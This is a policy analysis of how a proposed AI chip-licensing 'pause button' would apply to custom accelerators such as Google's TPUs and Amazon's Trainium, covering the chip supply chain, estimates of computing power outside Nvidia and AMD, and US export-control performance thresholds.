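# Applying a chip-licensing mandate to custom AI chips and new chip designers

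## The licensing proposal and how an AI chip gets made

A licensing mandate for AI chips is a proposed legal rule that would make every covered chip stop, or slow drastically, unless it held a valid signed permission that some authority renews at regular intervals. In an emergency, the authority could cut the world's AI computing within days or weeks by not renewing these permissions. No country has such a rule. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview from autumn 2026, the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation at all. The closest existing rules are US export controls, which restrict who may receive advanced chips and put duties on foundries (companies that manufacture chips to other companies' designs). These controls provide no way to switch off a chip that has already arrived.

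People who discuss hardware limits on AI usually have chips like Nvidia's in mind. In the Nautilus interview, the philosopher Wesley Holliday described a different hardware pause, in which factories would stop making chips that can train new models and make only chips that run existing ones. He explained "training-capable" chips as the kind that Nvidia makes. Nvidia and its rival AMD sell accelerators, the chips that do the bulk arithmetic of AI, to any buyer. But Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators, mainly for their own data centres, and so do a number of start-ups. Whether a mandate could apply to those designs depends on how the signed permission works and on who handles a chip before it starts computing.

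### Three signatures a week

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, set out a short version of the idea. Buterin co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, and his post mainly argues that people should speed up defensive technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, without handing more power to central authorities. The hardware scheme is his reply to critics in AI safety. They argued that strong AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which leaves too little time to build defences unless somebody also slows the dangerous work.

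Buterin's first answer is legal liability, which would fall on the users of an AI system and then on the firms that deploy or develop it. He would want a hardware capability to cut available computing worldwide by roughly 90 to 99 per cent, for one to two years at a critical moment, only if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability.

He describes the scheme in a few sentences. Industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, would contain a trusted chip that lets the machine keep running only if it receives all three required signatures from major international bodies once a week. At least one of these bodies would have no military affiliation. The signatures would also be device-independent, meaning that the signed message would not identify a particular machine. The same signatures would therefore work in every machine, and nobody would have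 a practical way to keep one running without keeping all of them running.

Buterin wants a signature that works everywhere or nowhere because he expects exemptions. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and governments by default exempt their own militaries from safety rules. Such a signature leaves much less room for exemptions than a legal order to shut down, which can acquire exceptions one at a time. He contrasts this with export controls, whose philosophy he describes as "we trust our side, but not the other side". He also sees the nuisance of fetching a signature every week as an advantage, since it would discourage anyone from extending the rule to laptops.

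Under this all-or-nothing design, if all three signatures are necessary, any one body can halt the world's AI computing by withholding its signature or losing its key. The post does not dwell on this problem, and Buterin does not say which bodies should have that power. He calls the scheme a stopgap, since a task that needs a supercomputer one year will probably run on a laptop five years later.

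He still supported the idea in December 2025. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* (Stocktwits, 2025) reports that he answered Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres by saying that policymakers and engineers should build a "pause button" for later use rather than slow AI now. By November 2026 he had warmed to slowing as well. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) quotes him saying that a slowdown in the growth of computing "seems quite net good". Slowing that growth is a separate policy that needs no special circuit in any chip.

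Buterin does not name a chip maker in the scheme. "Industrial-scale" hardware would include both Google and Nvidia accelerators, and he does not specify how a rule would get the trusted chip into either.

### How a signed permission keeps a chip running

The scheme uses ordinary digital signatures. A signing authority signs messages with a private key, which is a secret number. The chip carries the matching public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to forge one. Each week the authority signs and publishes a dated message (in effect, "chips may run until next Sunday"), and the data centre operator passes it to the chip. A small licence circuit inside the chip checks that the signature is valid and that the date is later than the last one it accepted. If so, the circuit allows computation until the period ends, then blocks it unless a new message has arrived.

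The chip has to stop by default, without anyone sending a stop command. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are in unknown places, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

The simple version is vulnerable because it relies on the date. An owner may be able to reuse last month's permission by turning back the chip's clock or wiping its record of the last message, because the old signature is still genuine. Petrie replaces the date with a random number. His design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across each accelerator, and each block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the authority signs and sends back. The block verifies the signature, adds a fixed amount to its allowance, and subtracts one for every operation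 it authorises. At zero it halts the logic it controls, perhaps a switch that routes data left or right, and the chip's results become useless. An old permission does not help an attacker, because it was signed for a different random number.

All this takes up little room. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, by Petrie's estimate, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a chip with 80 billion transistors. (The yardstick is again Nvidia's.)

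The random number removes the guarantee of equal treatment in Buterin's proposal. An authority that answers every block separately can approve one data centre and refuse the next, so equal treatment becomes a policy that the authority may keep or drop. Some proposals make deliberate use of this selectivity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a finer-grained scheme in which a verifier approves individual computing jobs in advance and the chips work only with a valid signature. Anyone drafting a mandate would have to choose between a permission that resists favouritism and one that resists replay, or find a design that does both.

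Policy papers often discuss location tracking alongside licensing, but it serves a different purpose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents it as a way for owners to show that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains the usual method, in which trusted servers at known locations send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near. A chip that answers wrongly or not at all keeps computing at full speed until someone acts on the reported failure. "Region locking" combines location tracking with the kind of gate used in licensing, which shuts down a chip that cannot prove its location.

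They also differ in maturity. Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Hardware off-switches are rated "requires R&D" because they are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari gives a lower rating, "speculative", to a scheme, related to the three-signature idea, in which several parties must all sign before a training run can start. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. A mandate would therefore mostly govern chips that nobody has designed yet, which is one reason to look at how companies design chips.

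### From architecture to data centre

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls time-limited licensing a "controllable pause button". Its proposal depends on manufacturers including the feature in future hardware, probably under a legal mandate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the states where production takes place require such features. Both proposals give little attention to the fact that several companies help make a modern accelerator, and the company whose name is on it usually does no manufacturing itself.

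Suppose a cloud company wants an accelerator for its own data centres, and the law requires the chip to contain security blocks like Petrie's.

At the architecture stage, the company's architects decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory, and how data will move between them. This is the natural point to add a licence circuit, since someone has to choose which operations it will gate, and Petrie concedes that integration needs real work from the leading designers. The company can also easily leave the circuit out at this stage. Outsiders do not normally see architecture documents, so unless the law gives an inspector access, only the people who left the circuit out will know it is missing.

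**Design service.** Many companies hand the next stage to a design-service company such as Broadcom, Marvell or MediaTek, which turns the architecture into a layout that a foundry can manufacture. Its engineers know the design well enough to notice a missing licence circuit, and they have the skill to add one. But they work for the customer and follow its specification. A duty on design-service companies would also miss any designer that does this work in-house.

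**Purchased circuit blocks.** Accelerator designers buy or borrow ready-made blocks for common functions, and Petrie relies on this practice when he calls adding security blocks a standard procedure. Free designs exist for some of the security blocks. Ansari mentions OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for a root of trust, the small protected circuit that holds keys and verifies the software a chip starts with. A supplier can guarantee that its licence circuit works, but not that the customer will connect it to a function the chip needs, and without that connection the circuit can't enforce the licence.

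Design software from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence converts the engineers' description into logic gates, places the gates and checks the layout. A vendor could in principle add a check that flags any layout without an approved licence circuit. But the design house runs the software itself, so this would count as inspection only if the design house passed the check's result to someone else.

**Foundry.** The finished layout goes to a foundry such as TSMC, which turns it into masks, the stencils for printing circuits on silicon. This stage has the fewest companies in the chain. Ansari names TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the companies that dominated advanced logic manufacturing in 2023. It is also the last chance to add or remove anything in the silicon. Petrie would hardwire the public key into the circuit so that nobody can set it wrongly afterwards. The signing authority would therefore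 have to exist and publish its key before the design is final.

A foundry has the complete geometry of the chip and can refuse an order, but it did not write the design, and the geometry does not identify what each circuit does. Petrie calls for an audit of the physical layout to confirm that several security blocks control every path for computation and data, so that no computation can bypass them. Since someone at the foundry could also alter a compliant design, he would have auditors take apart a sample of the manufactured chips and photograph the circuits.

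**Packager.** Another company, or another division of the foundry, joins the silicon dies to stacks of high-speed memory and seals them into a finished part. By this stage nobody can add a circuit to the processor die, but some designs put the licence circuit beside the processor instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, with both inside one tamper-proof enclosure. Buterin's "trusted hardware chip" sounds closer to this than to thousands of scattered blocks. Whoever assembles the enclosure could insert the separate part or leave it out.

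Petrie suggests putting some security blocks in the logic layer of the memory stacks as extra protection against tampering. That would extend the duties to memory makers, who supply custom accelerators as well as Nvidia's. Nobody seems to have developed the idea as a way to cover custom chips, and it would cover them only if they could not run properly on unmodified memory.

**Server.** A server builder mounts the parts on boards with network connections and control software. In Petrie's design, this outer layer only carries random numbers out and permissions back. The security blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted, so a careless or hostile builder could stop a chip from working but could not unlock it. The builder can also do a crude check by switching the machine on without a permission and seeing whether it computes.

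**Data centre.** The operator fetches permissions and supplies them to the chips. An inspector could repeat the switch-on test on randomly chosen machines, which fits Buterin's suggestion that random inspection could verify the scheme. The test catches a chip with no licence circuit, but it is much weaker against a chip that stops as required during an inspection and has a hidden way to bypass the circuit. A designer that also operates the data centre would be well placed to build such a bypass.

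### Merchant and custom chips

Most of these steps are similar for merchant chips, which are designed for sale to any buyer, and custom chips, which a company designs or commissions mainly for its own data centres. Google's TPU is the standard example of a custom chip. The process differs at the end, when the maker sells merchant chips to outside customers. Nvidia's customers run its accelerators, test them and complain about them, and have no stake in hiding a missing circuit. A regulator can also easily find Nvidia and AMD and attach a duty to each sale.

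With a custom chip, the same company may design the architecture, own the finished part, install it and operate it. dotmagazine (2026) says Google controls the entire stack, from the physical network to the silicon, and can therefore enforce policy across the links between thousands of TPUs. It also says Microsoft uses a separate chip called Cerberus as a root of trust, and a machine that fails Cerberus's checks cannot host customers' work. These companies already build hardware that withholds service from a machine in the wrong state, so a licence circuit is less exotic for them than it may sound. But Google and Microsoft set those conditions themselves. A mandate would require them to build in a condition that only an outsider could satisfy, and no separate buyer would be able to notice if they left themselves a way round it.

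A rule that named Nvidia and AMD would miss these designs. Even a rule requiring a licence circuit in every accelerator sold could miss many of them, because a company that designs a chip, pays a foundry to make it and installs it in its own building may never sell one. The size of this gap depends on how much of the world's AI computing already runs on such chips.

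## How much AI computing runs on chips from other designers

In September 2025, chips from designers other than Nvidia and AMD provided about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and made up nearly half of all AI chips. They would have kept running if every Nvidia and AMD accelerator, but no other chip, had contained a licence circuit and the signing authority had stopped renewing permissions. These shares come from adding up the quarterly estimates in *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI. The database's last complete quarter ended in September 2025. The evidence for 2026 is patchier, mostly contracts, company results and analysts' forecasts, but it points towards a larger share for other designers.

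### The custom programmes

Google accounts for most of the gap. It began designing its TPUs more than a decade ago to meet its own growing need for computing, and they are now in their eighth generation. According to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026), Google released two new processors at once in 2026 and planned to announce two variants, the TPU 8tx and the 8i Max, in November, with availability in 2027.

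Google designs the high-level architecture of a TPU. Broadcom turns this into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google, according to Epoch AI's methodology. Hart (2026), in *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon*, reports that Google and a second design-service company, Marvell, agreed in August 2026 to co-design custom chips for use with TPUs, in a deal that includes a stock warrant worth up to $12.2 billion.

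Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes TPU volumes, so Epoch estimates them from Broadcom's revenue, dividing Google's estimated spending by an estimated price per chip. The results add up to about 5.4 million TPUs between late 2022 and September 2025. These estimates are considerably uncertain. For the v6e, the most common model in the third quarter of 2025, Epoch gives 729,000 chips, with a 90 per cent interval of 563,000 to 921,000.

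Until 2026 Google used its TPUs itself or rented them out through its cloud. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that the company delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centres for the first time in the second quarter, with most of the revenue to come in 2027 (Tunguz, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that TPU sales will grow from $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion in 2028 (cited in The Straits Times). The estimate includes related software and hardware but excludes revenue from customers who use the chips through Google Cloud.

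Apple, Meta and Oracle are among the outside clients for Google's TPUs. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter post from late October, that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, that Oracle will rent them out, and that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing tied roughly $400 billion of computing commitments to them. It isn't always clear which of these deals put TPUs outside Google's own data centers. Meta already runs AI models in production on TPUs, but Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* says, despite its headline, that it is unclear where those chips are.

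The TPU is therefore now both a custom chip and a merchant chip, so a mandate that applied only to sales would treat identical TPUs differently.

Amazon runs the second-largest programme. Annapurna Labs, which Amazon acquired, designs the chips with Marvell and Alchip, and TSMC makes them. The current generation, Trainium3, became generally available in December 2025. Amazon had not disclosed its volumes by February 2026, and Epoch found only an old Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce about 180,000 of the chips in 2025.

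In February 2026 Amazon gave a firm number for its previous generation of chips, saying it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which would draw around 1.2 gigawatts when installed. Epoch had earlier put the total at 2.5 million, based on analysts' estimates and satellite images of data centres. An error that large in a well-studied programme is a reason to treat the other figures with caution. Amazon uses Trainium for its own services and rents it out, mainly to Anthropic. *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026), a column in the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch, reported in November that Amazon was widening the supply.

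The other American programmes are much smaller. Meta develops its MTIA chips with Broadcom and said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of them. Epoch thinks most of these were older models with a small fraction of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, because the latest version, the MTIA 300, was then new. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips but has published little about them. Epoch's database leaves out both programmes and the chip that OpenAI is developing with Broadcom. Epoch judges that chips from all the designers it leaves out, including start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, together provide less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

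The calculation should also include Huawei's Ascend chips, though Huawei is a Chinese company that US legislators could not simply add to a list. Epoch's best estimate for 2025 is about 800,000 Ascend chips.

### What a rule on Nvidia and AMD would miss

To compare different chips, Epoch converts them into H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100. Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.5 H100e, and the TPU v5e, a small chip that Google bought in large numbers in 2023 and 2024, is about 0.2. These figures are based on the chips' specifications, and a chip's memory or software can make it perform better or worse in practice.

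According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures to September 2025, Nvidia's chips provide 10.7 million H100e and AMD's provide 1.0 million, so the mandate would cover 11.7 million. It would miss the 4.9 million from Google (2.8 million), Amazon (1.5 million) and Huawei (0.6 million), or 29 per cent of the 16.5 million total.

But those quarterly figures still use the old, high estimate for Trainium2. With Amazon's own number instead, and the chips spread over time as Epoch now suggests, the missed share falls to 26 or 27 per cent. The range reflects uncertainty about the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips, of which Amazon may have deployed anywhere from 200,000 to a million in 2024. The table uses the corrected figures.

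| Designer | Chips installed by Sept 2025 | Computing power installed (H100e) | Chips added, Jan–Sept 2025 | Computing power added (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | 10.0m | 11.7m | 3.6m | 6.4m |
| Google | 5.4m | 2.8m | 2.1m | 1.9m |
| Amazon | 1.3–2.1m | 0.8–0.9m | 0.8m | 0.5m |
| Huawei | 1.1m | 0.6m | 0.6m | 0.4m |
| **Share missed** | **44–46%** | **26–27%** | **49%** | **30%** |

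"Installed" is a slight simplification, because Epoch counts chips delivered rather than chips switched on and does not subtract retired ones. The records for AMD, Amazon and Huawei also begin only in 2024.

The gap looks much bigger when measured in chips rather than computing power, because Google bought so many small chips. Computing power is the better measure for a pause, since five TPU v5e chips outside the rule matter about as much as one H100. But an inspector has to deal with individual chips, and would face nearly as many outside a rule covering only Nvidia and AMD as inside it.

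Spending is a third measure, but judging a mandate's reach by Nvidia's share of revenue would overestimate it. Epoch's prices imply that Google accounted for only about 7 per cent of spending on AI chips in the third quarter of 2025 but received about a fifth of the computing power. Google pays Broadcom roughly $4,000 for a v6e, while Nvidia charges around $25,000 for an H100 that is only slightly faster on paper.

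The estimate of 26 or 27 per cent is uncertain. Most of Epoch's intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. If Google, Amazon and Huawei all had one and a half times as many chips as the table shows, and Nvidia and AMD had exactly the number shown, the missed share would be 35 per cent. If those three had only two-thirds as many, it would be 19 per cent. This crude test probably overstates the uncertainty, because errors in separate quarters and companies should partly cancel. Including the designers that Epoch leaves out could only raise the missed share. If they held as much as 10 per cent of the world's computing power, it would rise to about 34 per cent.

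Epoch's estimates for the end of the year provide a rough check. They put Nvidia's total sales by then at over 13 million H100e, out of some 20 million from all the designers Epoch covers. AMD had sold about a million, so a rule covering only these two companies would again have missed a little under a third of the total.

A mandate that missed 26 per cent of the world's computing, the low end of the range, could cut the total by at most 74 per cent, even with perfect enforcement on every chip it covered. That would fall short of Buterin's cut of 90 per cent or more.

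On the 2025 figures, extending the rule to Google and Amazon would close most of the gap. It would leave out only Huawei, with about 4 per cent, among the designers that Epoch counts, plus whatever share belongs to those it doesn't count. But a list of names is a fragile basis for a rule, and the custom programmes are growing fast. Google added about twice as much computing power in the first nine months of 2025 as in all the earlier quarters on record. Nvidia, from a much larger base, added about 1.3 times its earlier total.

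Forecasts for the next few years are larger. Ming-Chi Kuo, a Taiwan-based analyst of chip supply chains, expects shipments of 8 to 9 million TPUs in 2027, 14 to 15 million in 2028 and 16 to 18 million in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*. If each 2027 chip only matched 2025's TPU v7, at 2.3 H100e, that year's shipments would total about 18 to 21 million H100e, compared with a worldwide stock of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

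This does not give a market share, because Nvidia's output is growing too. Kuo's numbers also call for some caution. He expects Google to ship 30 to 33 million TPUs across 2028 and 2029, with OpenAI seeking about 12 million and Anthropic about 14 million. That would leave about 4 to 7 million for Google and everyone else, which is surprisingly few.

### Which developers would keep training

A pause aims at the companies that train the most capable models, and they use much less than half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five of them at the end of 2025:

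| Developer | Computing used (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74m | 1.25–2.19m |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58m | 1.01–2.55m |
| Anthropic | 1.19m | 0.84–1.72m |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00m | 0.61–1.64m |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62m | 0.55–0.70m |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, roughly 30 per cent of the world's 20 million. DeepMind's share was about 8 per cent, so a mandate that missed only a small share of all computing could still miss an entire frontier developer.

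DeepMind is the developer least likely to be affected by a rule on Nvidia and AMD, because it trains and runs its models, including Gemini, on Google's TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that a company with computing power equivalent to a million Nvidia H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. DeepMind probably had more than that, and Google, its parent, could give it more in an emergency. Epoch AI also estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its TPUs, though part of it was serving cloud customers and other Google products.

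Anthropic uses both Nvidia and custom chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Trainium2 chips drew about half the power in Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, with a range of 35 to 70 per cent, and that Nvidia chips and TPUs drew the rest. Trainium2's share of computing power was nearer 45 per cent, because these chips do less computing per watt. TPUs are also custom chips, so more than half of Anthropic's computing may well have run on custom chips.

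This estimate has two weaknesses. The figure for the total size of Anthropic's fleet comes from a memo to investors by OpenAI, a competitor. It is also impossible to tell from the fleet alone which chips trained a particular Claude model, since the same machines are used to answer customers' questions. Epoch notes, however, that most of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 went to research and training.

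OpenAI relied mainly on Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, so the rule would have stopped most of its work. If DeepMind ran entirely on TPUs and Anthropic kept only its Trainium2 chips, the two would have retained about 2.1 million H100e, roughly a third of what all five developers used and more than OpenAI's whole fleet. With two leading developers still working, the rule would not have slowed frontier AI development much, and OpenAI would probably have objected to being stopped while they continued.

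The spared chips would also not stay with their current users. Once Nvidia's machines stopped, every developer would want to rent TPUs and Trainium, and moving a model to them is becoming easier. Tom's Hardware reports that Google has released software that lets programs written in PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, run on TPUs with little rewriting, and that Amazon has announced an equivalent for Trainium2 and Trainium3. The software Meta now runs in production serves finished models but does not train new ones. Still, a developer that had already adapted its code for TPUs could move at least some of its work within a pause of a year or two.

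## Defining a covered chip, including RISC-V designs

A mandate that went beyond Nvidia and AMD would need a definition of a covered chip that fits a Google TPU, an H100 and future designs from start-ups. Drafters could define covered chips by product or company name, level of computing performance, physical features such as the manufacturing process, or intended use. US export controls use each of these methods somewhere, which provides some evidence of how they work. However, the controls use their definition for a different purpose, which is to identify chips that may need a licence to be shipped to certain places or customers.

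A definition that lists chips by name is the easiest to write but goes out of date fastest. On Google's 2026 release schedule, a law that listed TPUs by model would have needed amending twice in a year. Lists of companies have a similar weakness. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes US export controls, describes how the office added 13 Chinese chip developers to its list of restricted parties in 2023 and 16 more companies in January 2025. It also describes persistent efforts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. Google is unlikely to use a shell company to avoid a mandate, but a new chip designer can appear between updates to the list.

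When the bureau does name a product, a numerical limit usually determines which chips the rule covers. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) eased the policy on exporting "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents" to China. The rule sets numerical limits on a chip's speed and memory bandwidth, and names the H200 and AMD's MI325X only as examples. A mandate could likewise name products to give readers a sense of scale and still apply to a chip that nobody has announced.

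### How export controls measure performance

The US measure of a chip's speed is total processing performance, or TPP. Its definition sits in control category 3A090, the entry for advanced chips in the list of goods under export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security printed the whole entry in a February 2025 correction to its due-diligence rule:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

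MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The formula includes a 2 because data sheets by convention count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of bits in the larger input to the multiplication. A chip whose data sheet lists 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second therefore has a TPP of 4,800, as does one listed at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

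If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation sums the performance of every processing unit on the chip, but excludes any speed gained from "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros.

The second measure relates speed to size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area, in square millimetres, includes all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced manufacturing processes. Paragraphs .a and .b of the category cover processors, and a chip falls under one of these if it meets either of that paragraph's tests. Paragraph .c covers a fast type of memory.

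| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023) describes paragraph .a as covering the most powerful data-centre chips and paragraph .b as covering weaker ones that are still suitable for training large AI systems. Neither paragraph covers a chip with a TPP under 4,800 if its maker did not design or market it for data centres.

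The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced paragraphs .a and .b in October 2023 to replace a more complicated set. The bureau changed many other rules in November 2026, including who needs an export licence and what foundries must do. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describe those changes but mention none to the thresholds.

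### Where existing chips fall

An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, which corresponds to some 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The TPP figure follows from a TechCrunch calculation, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that 12 million TPP equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s.

Epoch's H100 equivalents, the unit used in the previous section, compare chips by their 8-bit speed. Multiplying a design's H100 equivalents by 16,000 gives its rough TPP. The result would be too low for a chip that has a higher TPP at another bit length.

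| Chip | H100 equivalents | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 40,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 37,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 16,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.6 | 10,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.2 | 3,200 |

The Trainium2 figure is the roughest. It comes from dividing the computing power Amazon added between January and September 2025 by the number of chips, on the assumption that nearly all of them were Trainium2s.

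Four of the five chips are far above 4,800. Two of those are custom chips, but that doesn't affect the result. The v5e is below 4,800, so a mandate that adopted only that threshold would not cover it.

The density test would probably bring the v5e back into the category. At a TPP of 3,200, a chip falls under paragraph .a if its die area is about 540 square millimetres or less, because its density is then at least 5.92. With a larger die, up to 2,000 square millimetres, it falls under paragraph .b. To escape both paragraphs, a v5e would need an even larger die, more than about 45 millimetres on each side. Nobody can add a licence circuit to an existing v5e, but the same thresholds would apply to any small chip that Google designed after a mandate took effect.

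All this assumes that someone outside the company knows how fast the chip is. 3A090 uses the chip's theoretical maximum speed, which it takes to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's published material. This works well for merchant chips, because sellers want buyers to see a high figure. A company that builds a chip for its own data centres has no buyers to attract and need not publish anything.

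A mandate would therefore have to require a declaration from the design house and some way to test it. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register offers a model for the test. Before a shipment leaves for China, a laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must check the TPP, memory bandwidth and connection speed of the chips in a sample it picks. Google or Amazon could send chips to such a laboratory as easily as Nvidia can. Because the test comes after manufacture, too late to add a missing circuit, it would mainly deter false declarations.

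The declaration would also have to account for locked features. A designer could build a chip with twice the arithmetic units it needs, disable half of them in software and declare the lower speed. The phrase "theoretically possible" in the export regulation suggests that every unit on the chip counts. A mandate should make this explicit and exclude only units the manufacturer has destroyed.

### Designing to the threshold

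Designers can build chips that fall just below any published threshold. The first version of the US rule, from October 2022, took account of a chip's interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it learned within a year that chips outside the rule could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it covered. In 2023 it dropped the interconnect test and tightened the limits. A mandate should avoid any criterion that designers can fall short of without losing much capability. Slowing a chip's connections doesn't slow its arithmetic, and software can make up for some of the lost bandwidth.

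The density test was part of the same revision. It aims to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of equal combined power, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. It does this by making a medium-sized chip wasteful. Suppose a designer wants to match an H100 using data-centre chips that fall outside 3A090:

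- With chips just under 4,800 TPP, the density has to stay below 1.6. The designer needs between three and four chips, with a total of about 10,000 square millimetres of advanced silicon.
- With chips just under 2,400 TPP, the density limit is 3.2. That means about seven chips and 5,000 square millimetres.
- With chips just under 1,600 TPP, there is no density limit at all. About ten chips will do, and each can be as small as the designer can make it.

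So the test makes the first two options expensive but doesn't affect the third. It's also hard to cheat by padding the area with cheap silicon, because memory dies and logic dies with older planar transistors don't count.

A designer could also stay below the TPP threshold by using a shorter bit length. A chip that worked only with 4-bit numbers could perform almost 1,200 trillion operations per second before its TPP reached 4,800, twice as many as an 8-bit chip. This weighting is reasonable if a 4-bit operation is half as useful as an 8-bit one. If developers learn to do the same work with 4-bit numbers, TPP will understate what such a chip can do, though the chip would still be covered under the density test unless its die was larger than about 3,000 square millimetres.

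The 2023 rules partly addressed chips that narrowly missed the thresholds. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of chips that fell below the density threshold but went against the rule's original intention. Exporters had to notify the government about these chips in advance, and further restrictions could follow. A mandate could similarly require designers to notify a regulator about a chip at, for example, 1,590 TPP while they could still change the design.

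Performance measures also become outdated, so TPP will presumably need replacing some day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced an earlier measure, which counted millions of theoretical operations per second, with one in weighted trillions. The change implemented a December 2005 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls.

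An export regulator can revise a threshold much more easily than a signing authority could. If the regulator lowers a limit, the new limit can apply the next day to shipments of a chip that has been on sale for years. Under a licensing mandate, a lower limit would apply only to chips not yet made, and chips exempt under the old limit would lack a licence circuit for as long as they lasted. This is a strong reason to start low, perhaps at 1,600 TPP with no density condition for data-centre chips, and to accept that some harmless chips will carry a circuit they do not need.

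### Physical features

Performance is the property that matters in defining a covered chip, but a foundry may be unable to assess it. The Bureau of Industry and Security concedes that performance can be difficult to judge from a chip's design file, and that a foundry's contract with its customer may forbid the foundry to try. The bureau therefore gives foundries rules of thumb based on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors.

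These features make a poor definition on their own. The bureau originally told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion could cross the performance threshold. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 16,000. At that ratio, a chip at the 4,800 threshold would have about 24 billion. A much lower transistor limit would catch such chips, but it could also catch large chips that do little AI arithmetic, such as processors for ordinary servers or network equipment.

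High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in many accelerators, is easy to see and suggests serious AI use, but an accelerator can do without it. Paragraph 3A090.c defines this memory well, however, because it covers any memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package or stack, whether or not it follows the industry's official standard. A memory maker therefore gains nothing by departing slightly from the standard and renaming the product.

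A sensible mandate would define covered chips by performance and use physical features to decide which designs need a closer look. A foundry that received an order for a large chip on an advanced process would then ask for proof of the chip's total processing performance (TPP), instead of deciding from its size whether it is covered.

### What the chip is for

A definition based on use is appealing because Buterin wants his scheme to cover industrial hardware and leave consumers alone. 3A090 already makes a similar distinction. Below 4,800 TPP, the controls apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. Above that level, they apply to every chip, although those not intended for data centres qualify for some easier export procedures.

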